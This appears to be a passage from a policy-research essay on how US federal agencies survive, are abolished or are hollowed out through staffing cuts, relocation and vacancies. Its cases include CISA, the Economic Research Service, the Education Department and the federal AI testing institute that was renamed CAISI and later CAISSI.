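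Security agencies may also be safer because many of them are large. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kuipers and colleagues, 2017) followed 142 independent American agencies between 1933 and 2011, of which 74 ended. Agencies in the quarter with the smallest budgets ended at about three times the rate of the others. But Lewis studied 245 agencies and found that the size of an agency's initial budget had no significant effect. His sample included agencies inside departments as well as independent ones, so size may matter more for independent agencies, which have no parent department to protect them.

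Amy Zegart's *Flawed by Design* (1999) explains how the politics of security agencies differ from those of domestic ones. She examined the creation and development of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council. Terry Moe had emphasised interest groups and their allies in Congress in domestic policy. Zegart argued that they had less influence over security agencies because there were fewer interest groups, secrecy kept information from them, and most legislators gained little by taking an interest. Presidents and existing departments therefore did most of the bargaining over how the agencies were designed.

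Zegart considers the new agencies flawed from the start because the existing departments wanted to keep their own powers. After the Second World War, the Navy resisted proposals for a stronger unified military command. The 1947 law that created the CIA and gave the Joint Chiefs a permanent legal basis left the chiefs representing their separate services. Congress did not fundamentally strengthen their chairman until 1986, despite decades of complaints. In Zegart's account, an agency's later development depends mainly on its original design, on the continuing interests of presidents, departments and legislators, and on outside events.

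Her argument explains how a security agency can survive without working well, but not how often such agencies survive, because all three agencies she studied still exist. But Harry Truman closed the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, by executive order within weeks of the end of the war and divided its work between the State and War departments.

### Thin statistics on security agencies

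The main American studies of agency survival do not estimate the effect of a security mission, so they cannot support a claim that security agencies live longer. Lewis included the Defense Intelligence Agency and other security bodies in his data, but his models distinguish only regulatory, sales-financed and adjudicatory agencies and have no separate category for defence or security.

His finding that agencies are more likely to end in wartime cannot fill the gap, because it covers agencies of every kind. In the study of independent agencies, the estimated hazard of termination was about 10% lower in war years, but the difference was not statistically significant. That study covers a different group of agencies and a different period from his. It counted the Afghanistan and Iraq wars, and about 41% of its observations fell in war years.

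Security concerns can also lead governments to end agencies by reorganising them. In 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security absorbed all or part of 22 federal organisations. The Immigration and Naturalization Service ceased to exist, and three new agencies took over most of its work. The CIA survived despite its failures before the attacks, but a 2004 law transferred leadership of the intelligence agencies from its head to a new director of national intelligence.

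Threats that justify an agency may also disappear. Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress often repealed laws made for war soon after the war ended. Their result is about laws, but the same reasoning applies to an agency whose supporters describe it as a response to one enemy. An agency that deals with a continuing problem, such as attacks on computer networks, faces less of this danger.

### The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency

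CISA should have been well protected by both its bipartisan origins and its national-security mission. Trump signed its founding law in November 2018, and neither party opposed it. The law turned an existing part of the Department of Homeland Security into an agency with a clearer name, its own director and a statutory basis. CISA helps other federal agencies protect their networks. It also gives companies, local governments and election officials advice that is mostly non-binding.

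Trump's relationship with the agency broke down after the 2020 election. Its director, Chris Krebs, publicly rejected false claims of widespread fraud, and election officials working with CISA called the vote the most secure in American history. Trump fired Krebs on 17 November, almost exactly two years after signing the law.

Many Republicans also objected to the agency's work on false information. During the 2020 election, CISA forwarded reports of misleading posts from election officials to social media companies. Its defenders said that the companies decided for themselves whether to act, and that false information about voting could disrupt an election. Critics considered this practice government pressure to censor lawful speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue, and overturned a lower court's ruling that had restricted such contacts.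 It sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the government had acted lawfully.

By then this dispute had damaged support for the whole agency. In September 2023 more than a hundred House Republicans voted for an unsuccessful amendment to cut its budget by a quarter. Rand Paul, who in 2025 became chair of the Senate committee responsible for CISA, said he would like to eliminate the agency but doubted he could. Project 2025, a policy plan conservatives prepared for the next Republican president, proposed moving CISA to the Department of Transportation and ending its work on misinformation.

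The Trump administration did not try to repeal the 2018 law that created CISA when it returned to office. It put staff who worked on election security and false information on leave, and later ended funding for a centre that shared threat information with election offices. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had told senators that CISA had strayed from its mission and needed to be smaller. Officials were therefore criticising the agency's work outside cybersecurity, not the importance of cybersecurity itself.

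The cuts went well beyond the disputed work. CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 by December, after dismissals, resignations and early retirements. The department also reassigned some employees to immigration enforcement, a security mission the administration valued more. The White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by nearly $500 million, about a sixth, but the House Appropriations Committee proposed a cut of about $135 million.

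At the end of 2025, CISA still existed in law, but it had lost nearly a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed director. Its mission probably made abolishing it harder to defend, and the House committee's smaller cut suggests that some Republicans still valued its work. Despite that mission, the president's party turned against the agency, and it lost capacity it needed even for work that almost everyone agreed was cybersecurity.

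### The two agencies absorbed in 1999

The US Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had different legal origins but ended together. Dwight Eisenhower created the information agency by reorganisation plan in 1953 to explain American policy abroad and compete with Soviet propaganda. Congress created the arms control agency by statute in 1961, partly so that presidents would get advice on weapons agreements from a body separate from diplomats and the military.

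Their missions became harder to defend after the Cold War ended. Jesse Helms, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to move both agencies, along with USAID, into the State Department. Clinton resisted at first but accepted a compromise in 1997, when he also needed Senate approval for a treaty banning chemical weapons. The arms control agency joined the State Department on 1 April 1999 and most of the information agency followed on 1 October, but USAID stayed separate.

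Most of the work continued, as it usually does when an agency ends. The State Department took over arms control policy and educational exchanges, including the Fulbright programme, while government-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America came under a separate board. But the arms control agency existed partly to provide a separate voice in debates among senior officials, and moving its specialists into the State Department removed that independence even when they kept the same tasks.

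Lewis also notes that both agencies lost their organisational identity in the move, but they count as survivors in his estimates because his data end in 1997. A security agency can last for decades and then end when the original threat fades, so a study that stops too early may overstate how durable such agencies are.

In 2016 Congress revived the information agency's task as a security mission, passing legislation with sponsors from both parties that directed the State Department's Global Engagement Center to counter foreign propaganda. Republicans later accused the center of helping to suppress conservative opinions in the United States, and Congress let its authority expire in December 2024. The department moved some of its staff and work to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025. Foreign propaganda was still a security concern, but Republicans no longer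 trusted this organisation to deal with it.

### What relabelling can protect

Governments sometimes relabel an agency's work as security, as the British government did in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A new label can bring support from defence officials and make an agency more acceptable to politicians who distrusted its old purpose. Staff can also learn from it which work their political leaders now value.

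Evidence on mission changes offers some guidance, though it is not specifically about security labels. Kuipers and colleagues studied independent agencies and counted changes in the purposes they listed in the government's directory. These changes had no clear effect on survival overall, but their timing mattered. Agencies that changed their mission a year before Congress intervened in their affairs had about 7.4 times the usual hazard of ending. Those that changed it two years after an intervention had a hazard about 88% lower.

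Kuipers and colleagues suggest that an agency that changes before politicians ask it to may attract unwelcome attention, while one that responds to their decisions appears obedient. If so, a label chosen by a new government would be safer for an agency than one it adopts in the hope of pleasing that government. But an agency may also rewrite its mission because it already knows it is in trouble, in which case the change did not cause the danger. The estimates rest on few observations. Changes in the year before an intervention make up only about 1% of the total, and the protective effect of later changes is barely statistically significant.

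A security label is most likely to protect the tasks that clearly fit it. If an agency studies both cyberattacks and unfair treatment by automated systems, calling it a security agency strengthens the case for the cyberattack work and gives critics a reason to cut the work on unfair treatment. Staff may drop work outside the new mission before anyone orders them to. Even the favoured work may not protect the agency, because a government can move that work to a larger security organisation.

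Congress anticipated part of this problem when it moved the Coast Guard into the Department of Homeland Security. The 2002 law listed search and rescue, fisheries enforcement and environmental protection among the Coast Guard's non-security missions. It barred the department from substantially reducing the Coast Guard's ability to perform them without further legislation, with a limited exception for emergencies.

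## Hollowing out an agency without abolishing it

Few agencies have a law like the Coast Guard's, which protects its ability to work as well as its existence. Most founding statutes give an agency duties but set no minimum number of staff. A president who cannot persuade Congress to repeal such a law can still remove the staff, money or leaders the agency needs to carry it out.

### Sabotage, ordinary cuts and policy drift

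Two American law articles, both written after Trump's first term began, define this practice differently. In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) define it by what happens to the agency, which struggles to do what the law requires because a president has undermined its staffing, leadership, resources, expertise or reputation. They find earlier examples under Nixon and Reagan and warn that a president of either party could do the same.

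*Administrative Sabotage* (Noll, 2022) defines sabotage by motive, as a deliberate attempt by officials to kill or nullify a programme that Congress told them to run. In one example, Congress orders the tax service to audit 10,000 rich taxpayers a year and funds the work. Officials who only skip the audits are slacking, but if they also fire everyone able to do them, they are committing sabotage, because their successors cannot simply resume the audits.

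Motive is hard to prove because officials can nearly always give a technical reason for closing an office, and judges usually presume that officials act properly. Noll himself expects courts to stop few actions on grounds of sabotage. A definition based on effects is easier to apply and also covers damage that officials cause through carelessness.

The size and spread of a cut help distinguish hollowing out from ordinary savings. *The Trump Administration and the US Federal Government Workforce, One Year in* (Baehler, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense lost 8% of its staff in 2025 and Veterans Affairs lost 6%. An agency can usually absorb losses of that size by doing a little less of everything. The National Endowment for the Humanities lost 73%, although Congress refused to eliminate it.

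A legitimate change of priorities leaves the next government able to choose differently. Freeman and Jacobs contrast hollowing out with "substantive" deregulation, in which an agency repeals a rule or changes what it enforces. Officials usually have to explain these decisions publicly and defend them in court, and a new administration can reverse them fairly easily. For example, a new government can tell inspectors to resume pursuing small polluters, unless its predecessor dismissed them and closed their laboratory, in which case it first has to rebuild both.

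Policy drift can happen without any damage to an agency. The political scientist Jacob Hacker applied the term to American social programmes in 2004. A policy drifts when its rules stay the same while circumstances change, so that it achieves less. For example, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 into the 2020s, while inflation reduced what it could buy. Noll uses "drift" differently, to mean that an agency carries out a law in a way the legislators who wrote it did not want.

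Drift and hollowing out can overlap when Congress freezes an agency's budget. If the agency's costs rise by 3% a year, after ten years it can afford about 26% less, even though nobody voted for a cut.

### The methods

A formal layoff, which American officials call a reduction in force, normally requires 60 days' notice and follows rules about who must go first. Persuading people to resign avoids those rules. On 28 January 2025 the government's personnel office offered more than two million employees full pay until 30 September, mostly on leave, if they agreed to resign. Baehler gives estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 acceptances. Many who accepted said they did so under threat of later layoffs or relocation.

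This makes the official count of dismissals a poor guide. Between the inauguration and the end of 2025, the personnel office recorded 322,000 departures and 102,000 hires, a net loss of about a tenth of the civilian workforce. It classed only 24,000 of the departures as involuntary. *A Government in Chaos*, a critical review of the year by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, errs in the other direction. It attributes more than 300,000 dismissals to DOGE and agency leaders, apparently by counting nearly everyone who left, including people who retired or resigned by choice.

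Leaving leadership posts empty damages an agency less visibly. An acting head often has less authority than a permanent one and less reason to begin work that takes years. A president can use an acting appointment to put an opponent of the agency in charge without a Senate vote, as Trump did at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in both his terms. A board with too many vacancies loses its quorum. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act limits most acting service to 210 days, with several extensions, but Freeman and Jacobs conclude that presidents can work around it.

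A department can prompt resignations without a layoff by ordering staff to move to another city by a certain date. Those who refuse lose their jobs. People with working partners, children at school or good job offers elsewhere are especially likely to refuse, so the department has little control over which skills it loses.

Blocking spending can end work permanently, even if the money is later restored. According to the Partnership, the administration terminated more than $2 billion in medical research in 2025, which disrupted over 380 clinical trials involving 74,000 patients. If a court later orders the government to pay a grant, researchers still cannot recover the measurements they missed.

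Suppressing a research or statistics agency's publications removes its main product. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the Agriculture Department's annual survey of hunger. Trump also fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a disappointing jobs report. The bureau continued to publish, but its staff had seen that unwelcome numbers could get someone fired.

Leaders can also rewrite an agency's mission, as the Department of Homeland Security did when it narrowed CISA's work, or take routine decisions away from its managers. Early in 2025, the administration put a $1 limit on most government credit cards, and Food and Drug Administration laboratories could not order supplies. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem required her signature on every department contract above $100,000. During the Texas floods that July, disaster rescue teams waited more than 72 hours for approval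 of key purchases, according to the Partnership.

| Method | Who can stop it | How easily a successor can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and induced resignations | Congress, by requiring minimum staffing; courts and labour boards in some cases | Numbers can recover in a few years, but experience takes longer |
| Vacant or acting leadership | Courts, if an acting official serves unlawfully; the Senate cannot force a nomination | Quickly, if the Senate confirms a new head |
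| Relocation | Congress, through conditions on spending; courts, if officials broke the rules | Slowly, because most people who left have new jobs |
| Blocked spending | Congress, and courts if someone has the right to sue | Poorly, once the money expires or a project stops |
| Suppressed publication | Congress, by requiring the publication in law | Easily for a finished report; not at all for a survey nobody carried out |
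| Rewritten mission | Congress, by listing specific duties | Easily on paper, less so if specialists have left |
| Centralised control | The president or department head; Congress, by giving a decision to a named official | Immediately, though delays may already have done harm |

Congress could stop most of these methods, but it must usually pass a law to do so, which a president can veto. Supporters of a statutory agency, who can block its repeal by doing nothing, therefore usually need new legislation to stop it from being hollowed out.

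### The Economic Research Service

The Economic Research Service, an Agriculture Department agency staffed mostly by economists, studies farming, food and rural life. In August 2018 Sonny Perdue, the agriculture secretary, announced that he would move it out of Washington along with the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which awards research grants. He argued that the move would attract staff with agricultural training, bring the agencies closer to the people they served, and save money on pay and rent. In June 2019 he chose Kansas City. Staff had until 30 September to decide whether to go.

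Most of the figures below come from GAO's official review, *Agency Relocations* (2022). The average and lowest staff numbers and the engagement scores come from Casebolt's *What gets lost in the move*, an analysis for the Partnership.

| Measure at the Economic Research Service | Before | During the move | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent full-time staff | 298 on average in fiscal years 2017–18 | 144 in January 2020 | 285 in June 2022 |
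| Economists | 165 in September 2018 | 131 in September 2019 | 168 in September 2021 |
| Staff with two years' service or less | 16% in September 2018 | – | 66% in September 2021 |
| Staff engagement score, out of 100 | 66.6 in 2018 | 36.5 in 2019 | No comparable figure |
| Research reports | Usual level | About half the usual level | Close to the usual level in 2021 |
| Outlook reports required by statute | Steady | Steady | Steady |

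The service lost about half its staff, but its outlook reports, which forecast farm markets, held steady because the law specifically requires them and managers put them first. That left the remaining staff less time for research the law did not mention, so studies of subjects such as obesity, the opioid epidemic and herbicide damage came out late.

The grants institute had similar trouble. It lost seven of its eight budget staff, and its median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. Some annual payments to universities were about two months late.

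In 2020 the House Appropriations Committee described the two agencies as "shells of their former selves" and predicted that the lost knowledge would take years to replace. The committee was too pessimistic about staffing and output, which had largely recovered by late 2021. But most of the staff were new, and the number of reports doesn't measure whether inexperienced staff did equally good work. The proportion of Black employees at the research service had also fallen from 22% to 9%, and the drop persisted after hiring resumed.

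The arrival of a new president in January 2021 and pandemic rules allowing remote work also helped the service recover. Two years after the move, only about two-thirds of its staff were based in Kansas City. The case therefore shows what an agency can rebuild under favourable conditions, including leaders who want to rebuild it.

Mick Mulvaney, then acting White House chief of staff, gave a different reason from those Perdue stated. He told a Republican audience in August 2019 that moving jobs out of Washington was a wonderful way to streamline government, because federal employees were hard to fire and many would quit instead. His remark is unusually direct evidence of the motive that Noll's definition requires, but it does not prove that Perdue shared that motive.

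In April 2026 the department announced that it would again move research staff to Kansas City (Heller, 2026, *USDA announces relocations for research staff*). *Mass attrition looms as ERS and NIFA ordered to relocate* (2026), a press release from the union AFGE Local 3403, puts the 2019 loss among affected staff at 85% and says that 76% of those affected this time do not intend to go. Unions have an interest in high estimates, and some people who threaten to resign will stay. But department officials also anticipated, in a 2025 workforce plan disclosed in a lawsuit, that "a significant number" of employees would refuse to relocate (Farm Policy News, *USDA Moves Forward with Mandatory Relocation Despite Pushback*).

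### The Department of Education and the Supreme Court

Congress created the Department of Education in 1979, and Republicans have talked of abolishing it ever since. Abolishing it would take a new law, which in practice needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Trump administration began by cutting staff instead. The department had 4,133 employees when Trump returned to office. On 11 March 2025, the department announced layoffs that, together with resignations, would leave about 2,183, a fall of 47%.

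Linda McMahon, the education secretary, said that the department would still run every programme the law required, but in a television interview the same day she agreed that the layoffs were a first step towards closing it. Nine days later, Trump ordered her to prepare for closure as far as the law allowed. States, school districts and unions sued. In May, Judge Myong Joun of Massachusetts found that the department could not carry out its legal duties with so few people and ordered it to reinstate the dismissed employees.

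The Supreme Court dealt with two staffing cases that July. The first, *Trump v. AFGE*, concerned Trump's February order telling agencies across the government to prepare for large layoffs. A judge in California had blocked the order at about twenty agencies, ruling that a president needs Congress's permission for so large a reorganisation. On 8 July the Supreme Court lifted the block because it thought the instruction to plan layoffs was probably lawful, but it gave no view on any agency's plan. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed because the Court was not ruling on the plans themselves, and she noted that Trump had told agencies to follow the law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, accepting the lower judge's finding that the reorganisation had in effect already begun. Three days later, the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 people.

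The second case, *McMahon v. New York*, involved layoffs that had already happened. On 14 July the Court suspended Joun's order without explaining why. The government had argued that the states had no right to sue, that employment disputes belonged elsewhere, and that it was making the department more efficient rather than abolishing it. The majority may have accepted any of these arguments. Sotomayor, joined by Jackson and Elena Kagan, wrote in dissent that only Congress can abolish the department and that a president cannot get the same result by dismissing the staff who carry out the laws.

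Neither order settled whether the layoffs were legal, but together they left challengers with a serious timing problem. In *AFGE* the Court thought it too early to judge plans it had not seen. In *McMahon* the plan was public and complete, yet the Court let the dismissals go ahead while the case continued, and they took effect on 1 August. In November the department announced agreements for other departments, mainly Labor, to run many of its programmes.

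By the end of 2025 the office that manages federal student aid had lost 46% of its staff, according to Baehler. The civil rights office had spent $40 million paying employees to stay at home. In December, as complaints piled up, the department recalled about 200 of them. The backlog is a sign of lost output, but there is less evidence here than for the research service. Most of the available figures are for staffing rather than work completed, so we can't tell from them whether students and schools received worse service overall.

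### Control of federal personnel

Lewis (2026), in *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System*, interprets these cuts as part of a wider strategy that Trump's allies prepared during his four years out of office. The strategy rests on the unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives the president authority over every federal employee. The administration treats laws that conflict with this theory as invalid, often without waiting for a court to agree.

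Lewis explains how the strategy worked at each level. At the top, Trump dismissed legally protected commissioners, a power the Supreme Court later largely confirmed in *Slaughter*. In July 2025, he created Schedule G, a new class of political appointees. He also changed the rules for the Senior Executive Service, the managers between political appointees and ordinary staff. Appointees now chair the boards that choose new career executives, and loyalty to the president's policies counts most in judging performance. Meanwhile, he removed the leaders of the bodies that hear complaints from federal employees and whistleblowers, which made the other dismissals harder to contest.

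In Lewis's account, Trump also has little to lose in court. If judges approve an action, he gains a new power. If a case drags on until staff have left or money has expired, he still gets much of what he wanted. If he loses, he can tell supporters that he fought a corrupt system. Earlier presidents avoided doubtful legal claims partly because they feared the embarrassment of defeat. This is Lewis's interpretation, which he does not test, but it fits the case of the Education Department, which kept its smaller staff without winning a final ruling.

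Schedule Policy/Career could make this control more permanent. Trump created it as Schedule F at the end of his first term, Joe Biden revoked it, and Trump restored it on his first day back. Career employees whose work influences policy would lose the protections that let civil servants challenge a dismissal, so the government could fire them at will. The personnel office expects to move about 50,000 posts into the schedule, a little over 2% of the civilian workforce. It finalised the rules in February 2026, but no post had moved when Baehler wrote.

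Under the order, these employees need not personally support the president, but they can be dismissed for failing to "faithfully implement administration policies". Baehler objects that a civil servant's duty is to the law, which may conflict with a president's policies. She also reports that senior officials at some agencies were interpreting "policy" broadly enough to cover many unionised employees. An analyst who can lose her job at any time may leave an unwelcome finding out of a report, and the omission would not show up in staffing figures.

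### The case for the cuts

The administration's main argument is that voters elect the president, and the president cannot keep promises to them if permanent officials resist. Mulvaney defended his changes at the consumer bureau in 2018 by saying that elections have consequences. Trump left office in 2021 frustrated by opposition inside his own government, according to Lewis, and his supporters concluded that he had to control staff before he could control policy.

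Noll replies that Congress as a whole represents practically the same voters as the president, and that passing a law requires persuading many more people than one. He accepts that old laws may lag behind what voters now want, but regards this as a normal drawback of government by law. His argument against making a statute unworkable is persuasive, but it is a weaker answer to complaints that officials obstruct a president's lawful policies. There is little evidence of how common such obstruction is. Marissa Golden's study of the Reagan years, which Noll cites, found few signs that civil servants had sabotaged the president's programme. Noll also allows an exception for extreme cases, such as if a president had refused to enforce the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850.

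A second argument is that many agencies do work Congress never authorised. Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy argued in November 2024 that recent Supreme Court decisions had made thousands of federal rules invalid, so the government needed fewer people to enforce them. Lewis points out that Chief Justice John Roberts had explicitly said that earlier rulings upholding agencies' actions still stood. Abandoning so many rules at once might itself be the kind of major policy change the Court reserves for Congress.

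The administration also promised savings, but there is no agreed total for how much it saved. DOGE claimed $214 billion by October 2025, but reporters found many errors in its figures, and the Partnership cites experts who put the true amount below $2 billion. Some cuts plainly cost money. The Environmental Protection Agency paid $86.5 million to more than 2,600 employees on leave, then dismissed them. By November, researchers at the Brookings Institution had collected reports of more than 25,000 firings that agencies had then tried to reverse.

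An official quoted in Agricultural Business Council of Kansas City's *USDA Undertakes Major Reorganization* supports relocation because it would put researchers nearer the agricultural universities that train them. The USDA has denied that its plans will interrupt research, apart from projects that Congress chose not to fund. Moving an agency gradually, as posts fall vacant, could bring researchers nearer those universities without driving out experienced staff. A deadline of a few months is harder to justify on those grounds, especially after the 2019 relocation.

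### Measuring a hollowed-out agency

No single figure can identify a hollowed-out agency, but several together can.

| What to measure | Possible indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Net change in the agency's main professions | New recruits can hide a loss of experience |
| Experience | Share of staff with two years' service or less | It also rises when an agency grows quickly |
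| Leadership | Months without a permanent head | The Senate may have caused the delay |
| Money | Share of the appropriation committed before it expires | Officials may have spent it on something else |
| Output | Reports, inspections or decisions completed, with those required by law counted separately | Totals ignore quality |
| Independence | Findings that political officials delayed or withdrew | Outsiders may never hear of them |

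Staff counts need care. The Partnership cites an analysis showing that Veterans Affairs lost about 50,000 employees by November 2025, while Baehler reports a loss of 30,000 positions for the year. The first figure is probably higher because it leaves out new hires. Surveys can show problems before output falls, as they did at the research service in 2019, but the government cancelled its main staff survey in 2025.

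A researcher might count an agency as hollowed out if it loses at least a quarter of its core staff within two years and its output falls noticeably, while its legal duties stay the same. The one-quarter threshold is arbitrary, but it separates the cases here fairly well. The research service qualifies for 2019 and 2020, and Veterans Affairs does not. The Education Department and CISA meet the staffing test, but classifying them would require better figures on output. An agency with a frozen budget would decline too slowly to qualify, so drift would need a separate measure.

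Studies that record only formal endings count hollowed-out agencies as survivors, which can distort their conclusions about what protects an agency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile government attacks 20 of 100 agencies with a statute and 20 of 100 without one. Of the agencies it attacks, it abolishes all 20 without a statute but only five with one, and it hollows out the other 15. A study of formal endings would find that statutes cut the risk by 75%. If it also counted hollowed-out agencies, it would find no protection.

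Carpenter and Lewis left such agencies out partly because they expected most of them to be abolished later. But the research service recovered, so a study that recorded its 2019 losses as a death would also have been wrong. Researchers using survival analysis can account for this by classifying agencies each year as working, hollowed out or ended, and estimating how often they move between these conditions. They could then test whether a statute prevents the damage or only keeps the agency in existence long enough for a friendlier government to repair it.

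## The United States AI institute since 2023

The American government body that tests advanced AI systems has no founding statute, so an administration could close it without asking Congress. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The institute was to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, including evaluations of the most advanced ("frontier") models.

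Little more than a year later, the presidency changed party. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the institute survived the transition. Research on other agencies would have suggested a worse outcome, since the institute was young, had no statute and faced an unfriendly president. USAID, which did have a statute, stopped operating that summer. A single case cannot refute findings about averages, and the institute was so small that it might not have appeared in the directory Lewis used for his data. Still, its survival must have depended on something other than its legal basis.

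### Two new names

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said that dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. The centre continued testing and published a comparison of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, with leading American models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

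NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the centre test their models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do without them. Specialists from other agencies take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Security is therefore part of the centre's daily work as well as its public image.

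However, the administration has described the centre's purpose in different ways. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress that the centre should focus on standards because NIST is good at them. Four months later, NIST described the centre in its announcement mainly as a body that tests AI for national security and as the industry's main government contact for testing.

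In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is weak evidence of how the administration views the centre, because it followed a general order. In September Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, websites and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Pentagon's AI office also changed its name, and NIST changed the title of its general web page on AI, first published in 2017, to *Super intelligence*.

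Neither renaming would count as an ending under Lewis's definition, though the first might under broader ones.

### Money

The centre received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The statement that accompanies the spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, tells NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research, including "up to" $10 million through the centre. NIST could therefore give the centre less than $10 million and still follow the instruction.

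The centre also has a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money to improve their technology. A two-year loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, less than a fifth of its British counterpart's.

In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $993 million but to raise its spending on AI from $56 million to $73 million and add 34 posts. Two-thirds of the cut comes from one-off projects that members of Congress had added for 2026, but the rest of NIST's budget would still fall by about 28%. The administration was evidently willing to protect AI work inside a shrinking agency, but NIST could spend the extra money outside the centre.

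Congress has largely ignored earlier proposals to cut NIST, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. This time, a House subcommittee proposed $1.3 billion for NIST, down from $1.85 billion in 2026 (Rock-Torcivia, *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (2026)). The cut is about 14% if members' own projects are excluded from both figures. The full committee approved the bill 32 to 28 in May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026)).

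Senate Republicans released their own version in November, but late that month Congress had still not agreed on overall spending totals and the White House was preparing for another stopgap law (Defense Daily, *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*). A stopgap would probably keep the centre's funding near its 2026 level.

### Leaders and publications

No law protects the centre's director from dismissal. Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, became director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to a Commerce Department statement to Reuters cited in TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026).

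The head of NIST has been the centre's acting director ever since. The Senate confirms NIST's head (House Science Committee, 2026), so the centre has a leader with formal standing, but that person must also run an agency with more than 2,500 staff.

The centre has also become less open. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the three new testing agreements from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August Congress began asking why. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that testing and research were continuing, but outsiders can no longer check the results. The reduced openness and the departures of staff are possible signs of hollowing out, but there are no public figures for how many people or tests the centre has lost.

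### Closer to the White House

The centre's technical work seems to have had little influence on the government's main AI decisions in 2026. In one case, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre had apparently tested the technology days before it went offline, and officials had reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders. Neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to act on the centre's findings.

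By October there was a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of a report in The Information. They would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

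On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House arrangement had begun informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). The story relied on two former officials who asked not to be named, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Some people think this could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Anthropic episode supports this view, because good technical staff inside a standards agency had not been enough to influence the decision. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could make such policy.

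The critics are right that political control is a danger, but the centre's reporting line through NIST had not prevented it. The administration removed Burns and stopped publication while the centre still formally answered to NIST, although Kratsios and Cairncross may already have been involved. It is therefore unclear how much independence the centre could still have lost by the autumn.

An informal arrangement can also change quickly. By 23 November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was running the White House cyber office pending a Senate vote on a new head, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). Six weeks earlier, Cairncross had been due to supervise the centre's officials from that office.

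Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a group that coordinates federal policy on AI. Trump announced it on 4 October (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Vedomosti reports that a task force under Clayton has 120 days to assess AI's risks and recommend how the federal government should oversee it. That puts the deadline at about the end of January 2027. The task force could recommend giving the centre a clearer role, moving it elsewhere in government or giving it no role.

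Private auditors may take on some work similar to the centre's. In September, leading AI companies promised internal controls and outside audits under a voluntary agreement with Trump. They plan to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee overseeing the work to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The government might then see less need for its own testers. But it had not said how it would monitor the agreement, and the centre already employs people who could judge the auditors' work.

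### Who would defend it

The centre's most powerful potential defenders are the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre offers the companies a single point of contact in government and testing by specialists with access to classified information.

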